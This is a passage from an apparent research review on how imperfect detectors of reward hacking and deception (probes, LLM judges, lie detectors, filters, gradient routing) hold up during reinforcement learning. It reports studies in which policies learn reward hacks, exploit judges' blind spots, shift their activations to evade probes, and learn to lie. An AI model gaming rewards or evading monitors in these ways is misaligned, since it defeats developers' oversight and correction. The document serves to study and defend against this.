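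The filter also becomes less effective as hacking spreads. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, hacking grows at 10% of its unfiltered rate when 1% of rollouts are hacks, 18% when half are, and 51% when nine in ten are. This happens because each remaining hack has more influence once the filter has removed most of the others.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can add to this. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts on a problem the model cannot solve contains four hacks and twelve honest failures. Without a filter, each hack gets an advantage of +1.73, for a total of 6.9. If the filter removes three of the four hacks, the remaining one gets +3.46, so removing 75% of the hacks only halves the total push towards hacking.

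In reinforcement learning, then, a filter with a TPR below 100% cannot make hacking unprofitable, but it can delay hacking until after training ends. With no detector, the model in the earlier study by Wong, Engels and Nanda took about 80–100 steps to discover the loophole and start hacking. A tenfold slowdown would delay this to 800–1,000 steps, well beyond their 200-step runs. The policy also learns to solve more problems in the meantime, which reduces *D*.

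False alarms slow learning of the task because they leave fewer honest rollouts to learn from. At its loosest threshold, the deception probe would initially reduce a batch of 256 rollouts to about 154. That could be an acceptable loss for a TPR of 88%, whereas no penalty size was workable at the same threshold.

### Filtering experiments in reinforcement learning

In the earlier study, filtering with perfect labels worked nearly as well as a penalty, and both produced better coding performance than training without the loophole. But the policies trained with filtering hacked on 0.9% of test problems, compared with roughly zero under a penalty.

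The simple model predicts that hacking will not grow if the filter catches every hack. In the experiment, however, the filter removed only successful hacks, and failed attempts to overwrite the tests became more common during training. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. These earned full reward without counting as hacks, which probably reinforced overwriting. Azarbal and colleagues' filter also missed a related behaviour, but in this experiment nobody had prompted the model to hack.

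Filtering did worse than penalties when detectors were imperfect. Across all accuracy levels, hacking rose above 20% in four filtering runs and one penalty run. One of the three runs that filtered with a probe ended in hacking, as did two of the three that filtered with a judge. The same probe and judge prevented hacking when used for penalties. Three runs per setting is very few, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

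The judge caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, which under the simple model should have delayed hacking well past the end of a 200-step run, but some runs failed sooner. In one failed run, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens. The judge was much less accurate on long answers, and it began to flag nearly all of them. That left so few rollouts in each batch that a handful of missed hacks could determine the direction of training. Something similar happened in the failed probe run, where the filter eventually removed more than half of the rollouts.

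In their longer study, Wong and colleagues still applied the KL penalty to the rollouts that the filter dropped. They note that heavy filtering can leave a group with too few rollouts for a useful comparison, which reduces the effective batch size.

The results differed between probes and judges. When policies were penalised for being flagged by a probe, they learned to change their activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Filtering did not produce this change, but policies still learned hacks that the probe had failed to detect from the start. With judges, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

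The simple model may explain why both filters were too weak. At their standard settings, the probe caught 51% of hacks on labelled answers and the judge caught 67%. Under the model, a filter with those rates would delay hacking by a factor of two or three, to somewhere between 160 and 300 steps, so hacking would still appear before the runs ended at step 400.

Wong and colleagues then combined filtering with easier problems and a more sensitive probe in two other tasks. In the medical task, a model could earn half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An ordinary probe penalty had no effect on this behaviour. The combination reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the incentive, and lowered performance by about 1 point.

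The probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of the others, for a J of only 0.27. That may have been enough because the incentive to agree was weak. Half the patients suggested a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one, so a model that always agreed would earn about 0.75 points on average. Before training, the model answered about 25% of the standard questions correctly and 56% of the easier ones. Switching to easier questions therefore cut the advantage of always agreeing from about 0.50 to 0.19 points.

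In the biography task, the reward for detail encouraged the model to invent facts. The combination reduced invention by only 9 points, and filtering did slightly worse than a penalty would have. The probe had a true positive rate (TPR) of 68% on the test set but caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during training. A filter with a TPR of 30% leaves early growth at 70% of its normal rate.

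### Training only on correct answers

A filter can reverse the growth of hacking in a different kind of training, called rejection fine-tuning. Developers sample answers from a model, keep the correct ones, and train the model to imitate them. They discard failed answers, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them. A flagged hack is therefore treated like an honest failure, as if a penalty had removed its whole reward.

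Suppose every hack counts as correct and honest attempts succeed with probability *s*. Keeping correct answers and then filtering them multiplies the odds of hacking by

(1 − TPR) / [*s*(1 − FPR)]

Without a detector, this is 1/*s*. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the odds of hacking in the training set are nearly three times what they were in the model's own output. To make hacking rarer, the detector needs

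TPR > 1 − *s*(1 − FPR)

At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector needs a true positive rate of about 67% when the solve rate is 35%, and 81% when the solve rate is 20%. A detector with a lower true positive rate still improves the dataset, but not enough to offset the effect of selecting correct answers.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested this kind of training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In their maths and coding tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that leaked the answer. They counted a correct response as honest if the model still answered correctly when they replaced the hint with a wrong one.

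Their detector, GRIFT, uses gradients rather than relying on a model's stated reasoning. A response's gradient is the direction in which training on that response would change the model. For each response, GRIFT calculates the gradient for small sets of added parameters in five layers and compresses the result into a short vector. It then sorts the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer, in these experiments a strong language model, inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

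Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled answers from that checkpoint, and fine-tuned it on a filtered selection of the correct ones. They compared GRIFT with random selection and with TRACE, a detector that cuts a model's reasoning short and checks how early it can give the right answer. The third task was a multiple-choice logic test, where the model could earn reward by guessing. The table shows accuracy on honest work for maths and code, and overall test accuracy for logic.

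| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leaked hints | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

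On code, training on poorly filtered answers was worse than stopping at the checkpoint. One possible explanation is that the checkpoint's honest accuracy was about 20%, so by the condition above, a detector would need a TPR of roughly 80% to make hacking rarer. The code dataset probably also contained more hacks than the maths dataset to begin with. Judging by the checkpoint's test accuracy, the hints accounted for around 60% of its correct answers on code but only about a quarter on maths.

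On maths, 88% of the answers that GRIFT selected were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE, but the difference improved honest accuracy by only about 2 points. Filtering also did not stop the model from using the hints, since its accuracy on maths prompts with hints rose slightly, from 42.0% to 45.7%. On code, accuracy on prompts with hints fell from 49.5% to 32.8% with GRIFT and rose to 67.2% with TRACE.

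GRIFT has to be used early in training. Its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering method tends to split the data into groups of more equal size.

### Giving doubtful examples less weight

A developer can change how much weight an example gets instead of simply keeping or dropping it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model that learned without an answer key, by taking a vote among its own answers and treating the most common one as correct. A verifier checked the answers with an external tool, but only 25–39% of the answers it approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still improved results on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while counting only the approved answers made results worse.

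Suppose, for example, that 9 of 16 answers agree on the right result, 4 agree on a wrong one, and the verifier approves only two answers, both from those 4. If only approved answers count, the wrong result wins by two votes to none. If approved answers count three times as much as the others, the right result still wins by nine votes to eight. This extra weight lets a poor verifier decide close votes without overturning clear ones.

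This result may not carry over to misbehaviour. Wrong answers in a vote tend to differ, so they partly cancel out, but hacks all earn the reward. If flagged examples keep a weight *w*, the share of misbehaviour that still reaches the model rises from 1 − TPR to 1 − TPR × (1 − *w*). With a TPR of 90% and a weight of 0.25, the share is 32.5% instead of 10%. Partial weights therefore make most sense when a detector has many false alarms and honest data is scarce.

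Gupta and Joshi also report a more direct test on hacking. Researchers identified a direction in a model's activations that tracked its use of shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. The share of answers that were hacks fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini, a small language model, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### Filtering by predicted effect

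A filter can also judge an example by what the model would learn from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces one such method, MCVL, for agents that learn from stored transitions. Each transition records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

When a new transition has an unexpected reward, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the transition and one without it. It then scores both policies by how much reward the agent currently estimates their behaviour would earn. If the copy trained with the transition scores lower, MCVL discards the transition.

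The method's guarantees depend on the accuracy of these scores. Suppose each score is within ε of the policy's true value. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by at most 2ε, which leads to three results:

- MCVL rejects any transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.
- It never rejects one that would raise true performance by more than 2ε.
- A transition that it accepts lowers true performance by at most 2ε.

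With an exact simulation of the environment and enough test runs, Opryshko and colleagues show that ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here *n* is the number of simulated steps, γ is the discount applied to each later step, ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step, and ε_Q is the largest error in the estimated return after those steps. For γ = 0.99 and *n* = 100, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 1 give ε = 1.0. MCVL would then be guaranteed to reject a hack only if it lowers the true return by more than 2 points.

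This condition is demanding because ε_R and ε_Q are worst-case errors over all situations and actions. A reward model that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong about one hack would have a large ε. The limit of 2ε also applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many accepted transitions. But both copies go through the same evaluation, so their errors partly cancel and the real margin is probably smaller.

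In four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but it first needed some training data without hacks. In the game where the researchers tested MCVL without such data, it did no better than ordinary training. After 300 steps of preliminary training, it avoided hacking in every run.

Simpler filters did worse. One dropped every transition with an unexpected reward, which also removed useful information, so it never reached the best performance. Another compared the policy before and after a single training step. It did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step was too short for a hack to affect behaviour. When MCVL's forecasts were longer than one step but still too short, it missed some harmful transitions, and hacking developed more slowly but did not stop.

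Discarding suspicious transitions also worked better than punishing them, the opposite of what Wong, Engels and Nanda found earlier. Punishing works less well here for a reason specific to MCVL, which is that punished transitions stay in the agent's stored data and discourage the temporary copies from hacking. The copy trained with a new harmful transition then behaves much like the other copy, so MCVL can no longer detect that the transition is harmful.

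MCVL made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, and the experiments did not include language models. MCVL also cannot detect a hack that the agent's reward model already scores highly. In the boat race from the first section, for example, a reward model that had learned to give high scores to collecting power-ups would also score a policy that circled to collect them highly, and MCVL would accept the transitions that led to that policy.

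## What changes when the detector's errors follow a pattern?

A detector's average error rate describes the outputs on which developers tested it. During training, the outputs come from the policy, which learns to produce more of whatever earns reward. If the hacks the detector misses have a common feature that the policy can reproduce, the miss rate can rise from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

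### A detector with one blind spot

Suppose that a detector catches every hack of a common kind, which makes up 95% of hacks, and misses the other 5%, which are all of a rarer kind. Its TPR is therefore 95%, and with an FPR of 5% its J is 0.90. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a penalty of 3.0 requires a J above 0.65 when the policy solves 35% of problems, so this detector seems more than accurate enough. The average hack earns 0.65 points, less than the 1.40 that the average honest attempt earns.

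But the policy can favour hacks that earn more than average. Common hacks earn 0.5 points and rare ones earn 3.5. In a simple model of learning, each unit of training multiplies the odds of one kind of output relative to another by e raised to the difference between their rewards. The table shows what this model predicts if 1% of rollouts are hacks at the start.

| Units of training | Rollouts that are hacks | Rollouts that are hacks the detector catches | TPR |
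|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.39% | 49% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.15% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 69% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A developer who used the detector to count hacks would see the count fall to zero while the policy learned to hack almost all the time. If the detector instead missed a random 5% of hacks, both kinds of hack would average 0.65 points and the policy would stop hacking.

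The break-even condition therefore has to hold for every kind of hack separately:

λ × (TPR for that kind − FPR) > R_h − *s* × R_c

In this example, the detector would need to catch more than 70% of each kind of hack. A larger penalty can't help with a kind the detector never catches, because the penalty then falls only on honest work. Filtering can't stop those hacks either.

A blind spot does no harm if the policy never triggers it. Here the rare kind starts at 0.05% of rollouts, so with batches of 256, one would appear about every eight steps. If it started at one rollout in ten million, a run of 400 steps would probably never produce it. Gupta and Joshi therefore call an error exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger, the feature that causes the error, often enough for training to reinforce it.

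### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test of such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add one kind of error at a time and measure its effect. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Rewarding a wrong answer corresponds to a detector's miss, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm.

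| Error in the verifier | Correct after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct after training, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
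| Rejects answers containing a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most a few points, although OLMo's fell by more than 13 when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Rewarding a feature that the models could learn to produce did much more damage.

The models could add "Certainly" to the start of an answer and then do the arithmetic as before. Once nearly every answer earned full reward, good and bad rollouts no longer differed in reward, so learning stopped. Learning also stopped when the verifier accepted near misses, and by about step 50 it was rewarding almost every wrong answer. The 64.3% that Qwen reached with "Certainly" overstates what it learned, because the untrained model got 53.3% right with less random sampling.

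The word "python" led to collapse because it came with the models' harmful habit of writing code they had no way to run, then making up its output. Training reinforced the whole pattern, including the made-up output. The outcomes were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Which triggers do the most damage

To learn why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more training runs, each with a different short phrase as the trigger for full reward. Before training, they measured how often the model used each phrase and the phrase's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect verifier, which would not reward the phrase itself. Conditional advantage is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct answers and negative if it tends to appear in wrong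 ones.

The table shows four of the phrases.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with correct answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, but rare ones did little harm, probably because the policy was learning to solve the sums at the same time. As its ordinary answers improved, using the phrase offered less of an advantage over them, so a rare phrase could disappear before training had reinforced it much.

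Gupta and Joshi's summary, that the damage follows a trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency, is too simple for these examples. The product is only about twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", but one policy collapsed and the other trained almost normally.

These phrases all appeared in 5–15% of answers, so even the "rare" ones were far more common than most hacks are at the start of training. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking started at a far lower rate and still took over. The low damage from "let me verify" is therefore not evidence that rare hacks are safe. The policy in the arithmetic task could also learn to answer nearly every question honestly, which leaves less room for a hack to spread.

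Triggers that work only some of the time are much less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all, and training was almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi say this happened because the trigger's conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage depends on a perfect verifier's verdicts, so it can't change with how often the trigger works. The rewards explain the result better. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average. Honest attempts earned only 0.2 at the start, but a model that can learn to solve 90% of the sums will soon earn more by solving them. Small penalties succeeded for the same reason in Khalifa and colleagues'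 number puzzles. A detector may therefore be adequate if it catches a fair share of every kind of hack, even if it catches none reliably.

### How the average can mislead

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that a lower error rate can be worse for training. They took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept them on only one side, which removed about half of its errors and added none. Both versions ended up rewarding almost every wrong answer, but the one-sided version led to worse accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

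A very high error rate can also be fairly harmless. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it accepted almost no correct answers at first and its J was close to 0. Random errors at that rate would have prevented learning, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the program that identified the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

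This suggests that when a misbehaviour detector's false alarms are tied to a superficial feature, the policy mostly learns to drop that feature. If the false alarms cover a whole type of task, the policy can't avoid them and may learn nothing about that type of task.

The same error can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But accepting near misses made this model collapse at most tolerances, while the other two only reached a plateau. A developer who has used a detector safely with one model can't assume it will be safe with another.

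Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped limit the damage. With it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy still learned the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

### Errors that a policy cannot spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found much less harm from a verifier whose errors also follow a pattern. The study was preregistered, meaning that its author fixed the main tests before seeing the results. The verifier's errors came from MBPP, a real set of programming problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time, so the errors are not random.

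The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used a much larger set with about 105 tests per problem. Training rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on problems outside the training set, the models trained with the larger test set did only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

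The policy also did not learn to exploit the errors. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. An audit classed slightly under half of these programs as wrong and attributed the remaining failures to other causes, such as faulty extra tests.

Most of these errors were on particular problems. The researcher sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems that this check marked as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the others.

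These results fit with the arithmetic experiments if the effect of a detector's mistake depends on whether the policy can exploit it on many problems. A policy can write "Certainly" or overwrite `run_tests()` on any problem, so being rewarded for it on one problem makes the policy more likely to do it on others. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests for one problem is usually useless for another. On the problem where false rewards persisted longest, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so training had no single wrong answer to reinforce.

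The reward also did little to favour wrong programs over correct ones. Correct and wrong programs that passed the tests in the same group received the same reward. Wrong programs gained an advantage over correct ones only when every passing program in the group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups where any program passed. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs.

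The evidence is limited to small models and short training. Two other models of similar size gave broadly similar results for where the errors occurred, and doubling the training to 800 steps did not make false rewards more common. But performance outside the training set rose by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The effects might differ for larger models, or for longer training with more to learn.

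Many errors in real verifiers do seem to apply across problems. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, deliberately built faulty verifiers for maths answers, code and commands to other software. The false rewards clustered around recognisable types of wrong answer. In 94 of 100 trials, random search over a small set of answer templates needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the maths verifier accepted. It never needed more than four. These experiments did not train a language model, so they show only that such errors are easy to find.

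Gupta and Joshi describe studies in which language models found blind spots in judges. Against one judge, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the same stock phrase. Against another, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. A short test run may therefore miss a detector's blind spot because the policy hasn't found it yet.

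### Real detectors against simulated ones

Wong and colleagues' simulated detectors did at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy, partly because their errors were random and left no blind spots for a policy to exploit.

The fairest comparison is between the deception probe and the simulated detector with 70% accuracy, which had similar J values (0.41 and 0.40). The simulated detector did at least as well, although the probe was 76% accurate before training. The difference may not be entirely due to the pattern of errors, because the simulated detector also caught more of the hacks (70%, compared with 51% for the probe).

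In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. The policy's activations changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores only after hacking had become common. Better testing before training might have revealed the probe's blind spots, but it couldn't have measured this later change in activations.

The model trained with the standard judge penalty was only slightly better at solving problems than the untrained model, and far worse than models trained without the loophole. The model trained with the standard probe penalty was slightly worse than before training.

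A probe trained on this exploit suppressed hacking much better. It had caught 92% of hacks in a test before training, and its training data came from three earlier runs without a detector. When the researchers repeated those runs with the probe, none ended in hacking and the probe's scores stayed reliable. In seven runs that used the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking but became less accurate, because changes in the policy's activations lowered its scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The general deception probe's scores fell by 0.24.

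Stronger penalties made this trade-off sharper. Wong and colleagues compared the average size of the penalty with the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Runs with relatively larger penalties hacked less often (correlation −0.65), but the policy's activations changed more in the direction that lowered the probe's scores (correlation −0.24). The second relationship is weak, but it suggests that raising the penalty to make up for a poor detector also gives the policy more to gain from evading it.

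### How judges lose accuracy during training

The accuracy of the main judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it as a penalty. On outputs from these runs, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training fell by almost as much.

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19–50% |
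| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12–48% |

Part of a fall like this can occur without any evasion, because accuracy depends on the share of rollouts that are hacks. In the test before training, Qwen3 235B caught 67% of hacks and was 86% accurate overall. If every rollout became a hack and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would fall to 67%. Under the same assumptions, Kimi K2.5's accuracy would fall only from 92% to 87%. A higher share of hacks could therefore explain some of the loss, but only a small part of it for Kimi.

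It seems that the judges shared weaknesses, so outputs that got past one often got past the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges were so strongly correlated that together the judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Wong and colleagues caution that their result may be due to judges that were too weak, or to how they prompted them. The confidence intervals are also wide because there were only three runs.

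More capable judges generally lost less accuracy when the researchers used them for training. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both caught 67% of hacks, and their overall accuracy was 86% and 85% respectively. But policies trained with GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen, a difference that the judges' earlier error rates could not have predicted.

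It is unclear why the stronger judges held up better. They may have fewer blind spots that a policy can reach, or they may be less sensitive to superficial features of an answer. Letting a judge reason before scoring was not a reliable substitute for a stronger judge, since it helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate by the end of training. The researchers tested only four judges, so the link between a judge's general capability and how well it holds up needs more evidence.

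### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave varied a detector's TPR more systematically. Their dataset contains about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 5% of the data, then used it to help label the rest. Simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a detected lie only 5%.

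The detector was very good by ordinary standards, with an AUC of 0.993. At an FPR of about 0.1% it caught 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught 91%. Catching more than 99% raised the FPR above 10%. Every flag led to a review by an expensive labeller, so developers would have a financial reason to choose a threshold that catches fewer lies.

The researchers compared GRPO, in which the policy learns from its own answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO gives the policy much less chance to find answers that escape the detector. In the table of example results, the "stronger reward model" is one that learned from the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices.

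| Training method | Detector's TPR | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO with a stronger reward model | 88% | about 25% |
| GRPO with a stronger reward model | 70% | about 90% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, policies changed abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as the TPR fell. The change occurred at a TPR between 60% and 75%, and using the stronger reward model moved it towards the upper end of that range. DPO policies became only gradually more deceptive, and lied less than 25% of the time at realistic TPRs. But the original model already lied in 22% of its answers, so DPO's advantage was mostly that it did not teach the model to lie more.

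If lies escaped at random, a TPR above one third would have been enough for honesty to earn more reward than lying. The difference makes sense if the same threshold applies to each kind of lie separately. At an average TPR of 70%, up to 45% of lies could belong to kinds that the detector catches no more than a third of the time. At an average of 95%, the limit is 7.5%. A higher average therefore reduces the share of lies that could go undetected often enough to be worth telling, though it can't rule them out.

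A high TPR also makes the detector's remaining blind spots harder for the reward model to learn. When the detector caught nearly all lies, the reward model was trained on few undetected ones. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies at a TPR of 70%, about 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole change in behaviour, because the policies' deception rate changed much more sharply than the reward model's recognition rate. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the TPR that developers need.

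In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the detector evaluated every rollout directly, with no separate reward model between it and the policy. The policy could therefore find a blind spot in the detector even if no one had collected examples of it first.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a TPR of about 70%, lowering the penalty coefficient below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while raising it reduced deception towards zero. At a TPR of about 90%, the coefficient made much less difference. A strong KL penalty works only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also question whether it would be practical in large-scale training, where developers tend to use weaker penalties.

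The researchers also tried trusting the detector's flags without labeller review. Most policies were honest at TPRs of 80–90%, but deception seemed to increase again above 90%, where false alarms became common. One possible reason is that truthful answers with low rewards gave the reward model more information about what the detector flags. The result is preliminary, and one unusually deceptive policy at a TPR of 95% contributed to it.

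### How much recall is enough?

Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90% on the kind of data the policy will produce, a strong KL penalty, and a training method that limits exploration. In their tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, deception was low at every size once the TPR exceeded 90%.

Wong and colleagues don't propose a minimum, but their probe results suggest a similar figure. Probes that caught 88% or 92% of hacks suppressed hacking much better than the one that caught 51%. TPR alone doesn't explain the judges' results, since GLM 5.1 did much better than Qwen3 235B even though both had a TPR of 67%.

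A third study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used deception probes to train coding models that could cheat by writing known test answers into their programs. According to Wong and colleagues, it found that training against a probe can produce either an honest policy or one that hides its behaviour from the probe. Both studies found that activations can change in ways that defeat a probe. The earlier one linked this change to training that optimised directly against the probe's score, but Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough, even though it gives the policy no direct information about how the probe works.

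This disagreement is about the cause of evasion, so it doesn't contradict the figure of roughly 90%. But that figure is only a rough guide for penalties on known kinds of misbehaviour, because it comes from one dataset of lies and one coding exploit. The TPR also has to stay near 90% as the policy changes. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the probe's TPR during training was less than half its TPR in testing.

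## How many errors can gradient routing tolerate?

Gradient routing can tolerate many more misses than a penalty or a filter. In several experiments, it kept the rate of hacking low with detectors that missed most hacks, or every hack of certain kinds. Its tolerance for false alarms is much less certain, because only one group of researchers has varied them systematically, and did so in pretraining rather than reinforcement learning.

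### How the method works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues developed gradient routing mainly to remove knowledge from language models (*Gradient Routing*, 2024). The method uses each training example's label to decide which parts of its gradient to set to zero, so that some examples change only certain parameters. Cloud and colleagues added new neurons to a model, trained it so that examples with unwanted content mainly changed the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons.

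In the original version, labelled examples could still change some of the parameters that the developers kept. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed most of the ways this could happen. They also switched off the removable part while training on some examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

Ward and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and called their version GRAFT. Its two sets of added parameters are small groups of neurons in every layer, a "retain adapter" and a "forget adapter". Each training step then works as follows:

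1. The model attempts the training tasks with both adapters switched on, and the verifier scores the rollouts as usual.
2. The detector flags some of the rollouts.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
4. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, and the algorithm doubles their gradient.
5. The model also attempts tasks in an "anchor" environment, which ideally has no loophole, with the forget adapter switched off. These rollouts update only the retain adapter.

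After training, developers delete the forget adapter and deploy the model with only the retain adapter. Without the anchor environment, training would never directly test the model in this form.

The doubling in step 4 keeps the detector from acting as a mild penalty on the hacks it flags. An unflagged rollout changes two adapters and a flagged rollout changes only one, so if the gradients were the same size, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as missed ones. The policy would then gradually shift towards hacks that the detector misses.

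### Why evading the detector earns nothing

GRAFT uses the detector's verdict only to choose which parameters change, so a missed hack earns no more reward than a caught one.

In the group of 16 rollouts from the first section, three solutions and one hack each earned 3.5 points, and twelve failures each earned 0.5. If the detector flags the hack, GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the unflagged rollouts, which is 1.1, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group. The hack and the three solutions each get an advantage of +1.85, and each failure gets −0.46. Training reinforces the hack as strongly as a solution, but only in the forget adapter. If the detector had missed the hack, its advantage would have been +1.73, so the policy gains nothing by hiding it.

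The unflagged advantages in this example add up to zero. If GRAFT subtracted the average of the whole group, they would add up to less than zero, because the flagged hack raises that average. Ward and colleagues found that this made the retain adapter less stable on its own.

In the experiments on the smallest models, the detector's verdicts still affected some of the rewards. The researchers had no suitable anchor environment for these models, so they used the training tasks themselves, with the forget adapter off and a penalty on flagged rollouts. These anchor rollouts made up 128 of the 640 rollouts in each step.

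### Random misses in pretraining

The most precise measurements of how many misses gradient routing can tolerate come from experiments on removing knowledge, where researchers know the true label of every example. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, and these could update the whole model.

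When 20% of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens (short pieces of text) without labels. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the second number divided by the first "leakage", and here it was 0.7%. A filter would need a TPR of about 99.87% to let through only 965,000 of the roughly 718 million Spanish tokens in the data.

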